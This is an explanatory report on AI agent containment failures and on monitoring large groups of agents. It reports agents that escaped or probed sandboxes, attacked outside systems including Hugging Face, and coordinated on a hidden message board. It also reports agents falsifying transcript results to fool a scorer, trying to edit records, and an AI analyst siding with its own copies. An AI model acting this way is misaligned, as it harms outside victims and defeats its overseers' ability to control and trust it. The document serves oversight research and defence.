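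The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that a few runs led to sustained action against real people that went beyond the task. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the model involved, Mythos 5, had not escaped its sandbox and that the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

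OpenAI had another failure in September, when an agent got through a gap in its new internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

| Case | State of the outer boundary | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Closed, but agents found an unknown flaw | Stopped the model involved and paused some training |
| Anthropic and Irregular, April to July | Open by mistake | Paused cybersecurity tests, which had resumed by 31 August |
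| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | Open on purpose | Paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most testing around 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Restricted, but with a gap | Paused training and testing of its most capable models |

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch.

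### New rules for sealing a test

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation
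- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox
- confirm that every task has a solution
- state in the prompt which targets and actions are permitted
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent goes beyond its task

The prompt should give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" and avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the environment, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the agent to think that real systems are simulated.

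Anthropic added its own real-time classifier, which can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. It also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had to adapt the classifier for those environments so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

Before it resumed most of its work, the AI Security Institute tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

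In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) co-wrote the document. The practices apply to current AI systems as well as future ones. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directed federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

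Several of the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA apply to shared services. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should give agents access only to what their tasks require, discard infrastructure after one use, and route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved destinations. The agencies also advise operators to assume that agents will often find misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting agents.

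The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by "one or more" agents that compromises the operator's controls. OpenAI's message board would probably have met this definition before the attack on Hugging Face. The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply to a group. It excludes actions directed by the operator or an adversary, but in July agents often acted on each other's instructions. The definition works best if operators apply it to the whole population, since nobody outside the group ordered the attack.

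Leaders should approve a start or restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. This makes them responsible for the decision but lets each organisation choose its own standard.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave outside victims dangerously exposed. The eighth practice asks operators to coordinate with affected parties, but this helps only after an operator has noticed the incident. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion on its own. The Australian government has since published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

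### Safety cases for containment

Following rules does not show that they are enough. To show that, engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For containment, the main claim might be that no agent in a training run can affect outside systems. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would cover the sandbox, the network, every shared service and the staff's ability to stop the run.

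On 29 September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning that consist of alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, for containment, developers would use saved versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could reach, including the internet cache. They would repeat these attacks and close any gaps they found. They would also store transcripts so that nobody could alter them, and pause a run automatically if a monitor detected a serious problem.

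The proposal would have required engineers to consider the package server explicitly, which is an advantage over a general claim that the agents are in a sandbox. But the proposal does not cover the use of models after training, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be a great improvement.

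Failed escape attempts are weak evidence of secure isolation when a developer plans a very large number of runs. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit of 3/n. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 300 escapes. This calculation assumes that agents try equally hard in the tests and the later runs, and that the model does not improve. Models do improve during training, so developers would have to repeat the tests as training continued.

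By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and concluded that frontier training should take place without live internet access for now, and that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. On 30 November, it proposed common limits for the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common rules, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals.

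### What a sealed test can miss

Strict isolation can make a model seem less capable than it will be in use. An agent tested alone gets none of the help that OpenAI's agents gave each other in July, but it may well work in a team once deployed. A low score from isolated agents is therefore weak evidence that a team of the same agents is harmless.

Evaluators can deliberately test agents as a team by placing a whole group in one sealed environment with an approved communication tool. But this gives them fewer independent attempts at a task, since a thousand isolated agents provide a thousand attempts and ten groups of a hundred provide only ten. If the true success rate is 50 percent, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 1.6 percentage points with a thousand attempts and 16 points with ten. Evaluators would need isolated tests to estimate precisely what an agent can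 do, as well as group tests for a rougher estimate of what a group can do.

Evaluators also weigh realism against risk when deciding whether to give agents internet access. Real attackers can look up documentation and download tools, so a test without the internet may understate a model's capabilities. A stored copy of the web restores some of this knowledge but doesn't let agents interact with live services. Evaluators could build simulated services instead, at greater expense. Anthropic now withholds internet access by default when testing models with reduced safeguards, and has called for a broader discussion of when the added realism is worth the risk.

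### Tasks with no permitted solution

Isolation is easier to maintain if agents have less reason to test it. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board as their tasks got harder and as they spent longer reasoning. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when an agent had difficulty reaching its intended target and looked for another.

The same problem can begin in training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

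To measure the effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which agents could cheat. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it had not behaved as badly before the training. This comparison is good evidence that training on these environments changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of how often such a model would attack real systems, because another language model simulated the results of all its actions.

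Removing every faulty task is difficult because an impossible task can look like a very hard one. For example, the estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible exceeds the 22 percent that OpenAI's models never solved, so either the estimate is too high or agents solved some of the "impossible" tasks by an unintended route. Deleting every task that no model has solved would also remove the tasks most likely to show that a new model is stronger. Evaluators could instead require each task's author to supply a working solution and keep it out of the agents' reach.

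An impossible task can be useful if evaluators include it deliberately. Anthropic has updated its pre-release tests to include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stays within its limits when it cannot succeed.

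## How the communication of a large group is monitored and reconstructed

In most monitoring of AI agents, a program or a person reads one transcript at a time and decides whether the agent broke a rule. This can miss a plan that many agents carry out together. If one agent asks others how much budget they have left, a second writes a short program, and a third runs it just before finishing its task, each transcript may look minor, but together they could be an experiment on the scorer, like those the OpenAI agents ran in July 2026. Many of the July transcripts would have alarmed a reader on their own because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but a more careful group might not write about it openly.

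Counting how many agents in a population do something can reveal a change that no single transcript shows. Suppose 1 percent of agents normally make an odd request to an outside server. Among 1,000 agents, about ten would do so, and none would deserve much attention. If sixty do it, something has changed, even though each request looks as harmless as before. The count doesn't prove that the agents coordinated, because copies of one model can act alike without contact. To find out whether they did, an operator needs a record of who passed what to whom.

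### What message records can measure

Agents used part of OpenAI's package server as their main message board. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the prefix agents gave their messages. Wijk and colleagues found that 87 percent of the "zz" entries were fragments of files, which agents had to split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The 1.2 million entries made up little more than 70,000 messages and files, so counting entries would mostly have measured file transfers.

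The most basic measure is who writes to whom. The investigators counted 24,778 messages addressed to or from a named agent, about two in five of the readable messages, using a strict rule that probably missed many others. Everyone could read everything, but the graph of direct exchanges was sparse, since these messages can have used at most 1.7 percent of the 1.4 million possible one-way links among 1,200 agents.

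A board like this doesn't record who reads each message, so the investigators used the agents' transcripts to trace whom a message influenced. For each stretch of a transcript that fitted into an agent's context, an AI classifier picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and reacted to. The investigators then matched the two lists to link writers to readers.

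Once there is a graph, a program can describe each agent's place in it. Yee and Koh calculated five numbers for every agent on Moltbook:

- how much contact it receives from others
- how much contact it makes
- how often it lies on the shortest path between two other agents (betweenness)
- how many of its contacts are also in contact with each other (clustering)
- how much contact it gets from agents that are themselves well connected (PageRank)

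Betweenness helps find an agent that joins two otherwise separate groups, even though that agent may have very few links. Sorting agents into roles with these numbers is less reliable than it looks. Yee and Koh report a separation score of 0.91 out of 1 for their groups, but point out that it mainly reflects the gap between a small active core and the many agents that did very little.

A second measure is how concentrated assignments are. The leading coordinator's share on OpenAI's board fell from about 20 to about 5 percent, but other large coordinators had become active in the meantime, so the fall does not show that the group became less centralised. Economists avoid this problem by adding up the squares of all the shares. If ten agents each make 10 percent of the assignments, the sum is 0.1, and if one makes 55 percent and nine make 5 percent each, it is about 0.33. Wijk and colleagues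 give a share for only one agent, so nobody can calculate the sum for the board from their report.

Counting only direct assignments also underestimates a coordinator's reach, because agents who receive work may pass it on, as they often did on the board. A monitor should therefore follow chains of delegation too.

The third measure is how fast agents join. The number of agents that had posted on OpenAI's board rose from 53 after three hours to 76 after six. Many more arrived on 10 and 11 July, but part of that surge came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on those days. For the attack, the investigators instead measured the share of agents already on the board that were taking part. This is a better measure because new launches can't explain why that share jumped to more than 90 percent within hours.

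Finally, a monitor can measure which topic dominates. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of the messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Among the messages that a classifier rated very important, the figure was about 90 percent. The investigators also made a weighted count, in which the classifier scored each reading of a message from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did, and they squared the score. Three readings scored 5 therefore outweigh ten readings scored 1, by 75 to 10. The weighting keeps many minor messages from hiding a few decisive ones, but it makes the result depend on the classifier's judgement.

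These figures were all calculated afterward. To calculate them during a run, OpenAI would have had to know that the board existed and which entries were messages.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, and finished with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so no one could have read them all.

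1. The investigators put the files on the board back together, decoding 4,489 of the 5,855 they identified, and sorted the other messages by their opening words.
2. They worked out when each action took place. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators used moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the rest from those.
3. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents, deceiving people or trying to alert them. It explained each example and rated its importance.
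4. Further Sol agents read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, followed them up in the transcripts and wrote reports. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project.
5. People read many board messages and selected parts of transcripts, mostly passages that the AI analysts had brought to their attention.

The estimated times were usually accurate. When the investigators hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours, half of about 139,000 predictions were within 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. However, known times tend to occur close together, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy in stretches with few of them. The worst prediction was about nine hours off. Errors in the estimated times matter for any claim about which agent had an idea first.

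The analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, a similar study of 10,000 agents would cost around $3 million. This estimate is rough, because the credits also paid for false starts and repeated analyses, and transcripts differ in length. Still, an operator could hardly study every large run this way, and would need cheaper measures to decide which runs to analyze in this much detail.

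The investigators checked whether they had the right transcripts. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 15 messages about the attack from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger check suggested that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

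OpenAI then used a simpler rule and collected the transcript of every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the board's location. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent in the set. With one failure in 100, the true share of missing authors could still be as high as about 5 percent, but this is a clear improvement. The check is convincing because it compares two records that OpenAI collected separately.

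The larger set also changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. They could follow projects from agent to agent only with the third set, because choosing the most suspicious transcripts had left out much of what connected them.

### Gaps in the record and an unreliable analyst

The final set was still incomplete because some transcripts broke off early and others had lost activity when an agent's container reset. The investigators think they had a bit over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board. Agents also wrote to each other elsewhere, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that went through the package server. The investigators consider this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. A few exchanges took place on outside services,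 for which neither OpenAI nor the investigators had a full record.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. People can check ten results by hand, but not thousands, and checking them doesn't reveal the cases that the search missed. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings.

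GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models used to analyze the attack, had also run some of the agents in it. Wijk and colleagues found that the Sol analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

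The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying, but they could not rule it out and doubted they would have noticed. A model from a different developer would have been a useful second reader because it would not have been judging copies of itself, though it might share some of Sol's weaknesses.

The investigators could not, however, have covered this material in six days without AI analysts. The investigators' findings are strongest on what can be counted or traced in the records, such as the number of messages or the author of a post. Their findings on motives and on how impressive the coordination was are weaker because they depend more on the analysts' summaries.

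### When the transcript itself is altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. Wijk and colleagues report that all the cases they saw were small tests and easy to notice. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but a false entry also misleads a human reader about what happened.

The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed some cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified results. Better falsifications are less likely to be counted, so the lack of sophisticated cases is only weak evidence that there were none. Wijk and colleagues reply that if there had been sophisticated cases, they would expect to see some attempts of middling quality too, and they saw none. This is reasonable, but it assumes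 that their search would have found such attempts.

Having many agents makes it harder for one of them to hide a conversation. If an agent falsifies its own transcript, its messages are still on the board and in the transcripts of the agents that read them, so it would have to alter those too. An action that no other agent saw is easier to hide, since the only record of it may be the transcript that the agent can falsify.

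The board may also have been unreliable. Agents sometimes tried to delete or edit messages. The investigators never saw an attempt succeed, but agents had gained wide access to the system running the server by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until a day later. An operator who wants reliable evidence should keep at least one record that agents cannot access and compare the others with it.

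A search found no evidence that the agents shaped their written reasoning to fool the scorer, perhaps because they assumed that the scorer would not read it. Monitors can't count on agents leaving their reasoning unaltered, especially if future models learn that people do read it.

### Diagnosing a failure from the shape of the graph

Reading transcripts separately can miss ordinary mistakes as well as harmful plans. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes a team of agents that was writing a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares a number, and the next review accepted them. The last exchange looks fine by itself. A reader can see the fault only by knowing that the tester had access to the reviewer's request and should have acted on it.

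The paper's system, MAScope, uses the communication topology to find such faults. In its first stage, it applies a language model and fixed rules to the record of a run to extract up to 24 relations, such as one agent controlling another or reading from a shared pool. Each relation must come with cited evidence. The system then uses these relations to classify the team as layered, centralised, decentralised or based on a shared message pool.

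In the second stage, another model reads the record and decides which of 14 kinds of failure occurred. It also receives the topology, a short description of the failures typical of it, and how often they occurred in earlier runs. For example, information tends to get lost as it passes down the layers of a layered team, while in centralised teams the central agent's checks tend to go wrong.

The first stage identified the right topology in 93.8 percent of 851 ordinary runs. In 408 runs that all used the same software framework, so that the framework gave no clue to the topology, it was right in 76.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It was least accurate on shared pools, at 56.9 percent, and this weakness matters because OpenAI's agents used a shared store.

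For the second stage, the researchers used a score called macro-F1. For each kind of failure, they combined precision P (the share of reported failures that are real) with recall R (the share of real failures that the model reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They then averaged F1 over the 14 kinds of failure. A model that is right in 35 percent of its reports and finds 35 percent of the failures scores 0.35.

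| Runs | Model | Record only | With the correct topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 851 ordinary runs | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 ordinary runs | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 runs with planted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 961 runs with planted faults | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The doubling in the first row is weak evidence that topology helps, because each framework in the ordinary runs had only one topology. Telling the model the topology effectively told it the framework, and the typical failures may have come from the framework's software or instructions instead. The smaller model's gain fell from 0.177 to 0.017 on the runs with planted faults, which cover other frameworks. Knowing the topology probably helps a little, but even the best-scoring method in the table misses or wrongly reports a great many failures.

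The method's main advantage is its low cost. The smaller model still scored 0.346 when the topology had to be worked out first. Over 1,000 runs of a team with a fixed structure, the method would cost an estimated 6 percent as much as using gpt-5.4 each time. The savings would be smaller for a board like OpenAI's, whose structure changed within hours. Twenty-four relations are also far too few to describe 1,200 agents.

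### Populations without a single operator

OpenAI could collect its agents' transcripts and switch the agents off. On the open internet, agents belong to many owners, and nobody has all the records. Three works from 2025 consider how to oversee such populations.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like the Anthropic agents whose code changes clashed. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't, as on OpenAI's board. The report also lists seven risk factors, including network effects and "emergent agency", in which a group acts in ways its members would not alone. One case study covers unprompted attacks on overseer agents, a danger for any scheme in which AI systems monitor each other.

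In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify markets of agents by whether someone designed them and by how permeable their boundaries are. Permeability can be adjusted to the risk. Agents meant for a high-risk sector might first have to prove themselves in a sealed market, while those meant for low-risk work would not. Agents could also trade in their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash in their market would not immediately spread to people. As a warning, the paper cites the 2010 "flash crash", which many researchers attribute to automated trading. Because agents act too fast for people to intervene, the limits would have to be in place beforehand.

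A laboratory can isolate its own tests, but no single company or owner can set the permeability of an economy, because it depends on what everyone does. A company that isolates its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect that, without coordinated action, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. AGI here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Testing each agent separately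 would not reveal what the four can do together.

They suggest watching for three signs:

- the most difficult tasks that groups of agents can complete are becoming harder
- new combinations of agents are producing new abilities more often
- stable clusters with heavy traffic are forming in the graph of who interacts with whom

The first two signs require a comparison with what single agents can do, which takes substantial resources. OpenAI made no such comparison for the Navier–Stokes problem, so even its best-known result isn't a clear case. The third sign requires only message records, but heavy traffic doesn't demonstrate ability. Much of the traffic on OpenAI's board was file fragments, and some was wrong predictions about when containers would reset.

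The paper proposes four layers of defence: rules for the market, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Under the market rules, agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check actions such as payments before they took effect. If 10,000 agents each proposed one such action an hour and each check took a minute, the operator would need about 170 people working at all times. In practice, people could check only the riskiest actions, and software would have to select them.

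Researchers and companies have tested some of these ideas, though rarely in the form that the proposals describe.

| Idea | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A boundary with limited openings | In use at AI laboratories, where agents have found gaps in it |
| Watching the interaction graph | Applied to records from OpenAI's board and Moltbook after the event |
| Comparing groups with single agents | Controlled experiments, mostly with up to 100 agents |
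| Separate currencies and market rules for agents | Mainly arguments and comparisons with human markets |

Tomašev and colleagues say that their layers would give robust protection if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. The July investigation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was both subject and analyst, suggests that this condition is hard to meet. If a model tends to side with other agents, that tendency can weaken both the agents' own restraint and the monitoring meant to compensate when that restraint fails.
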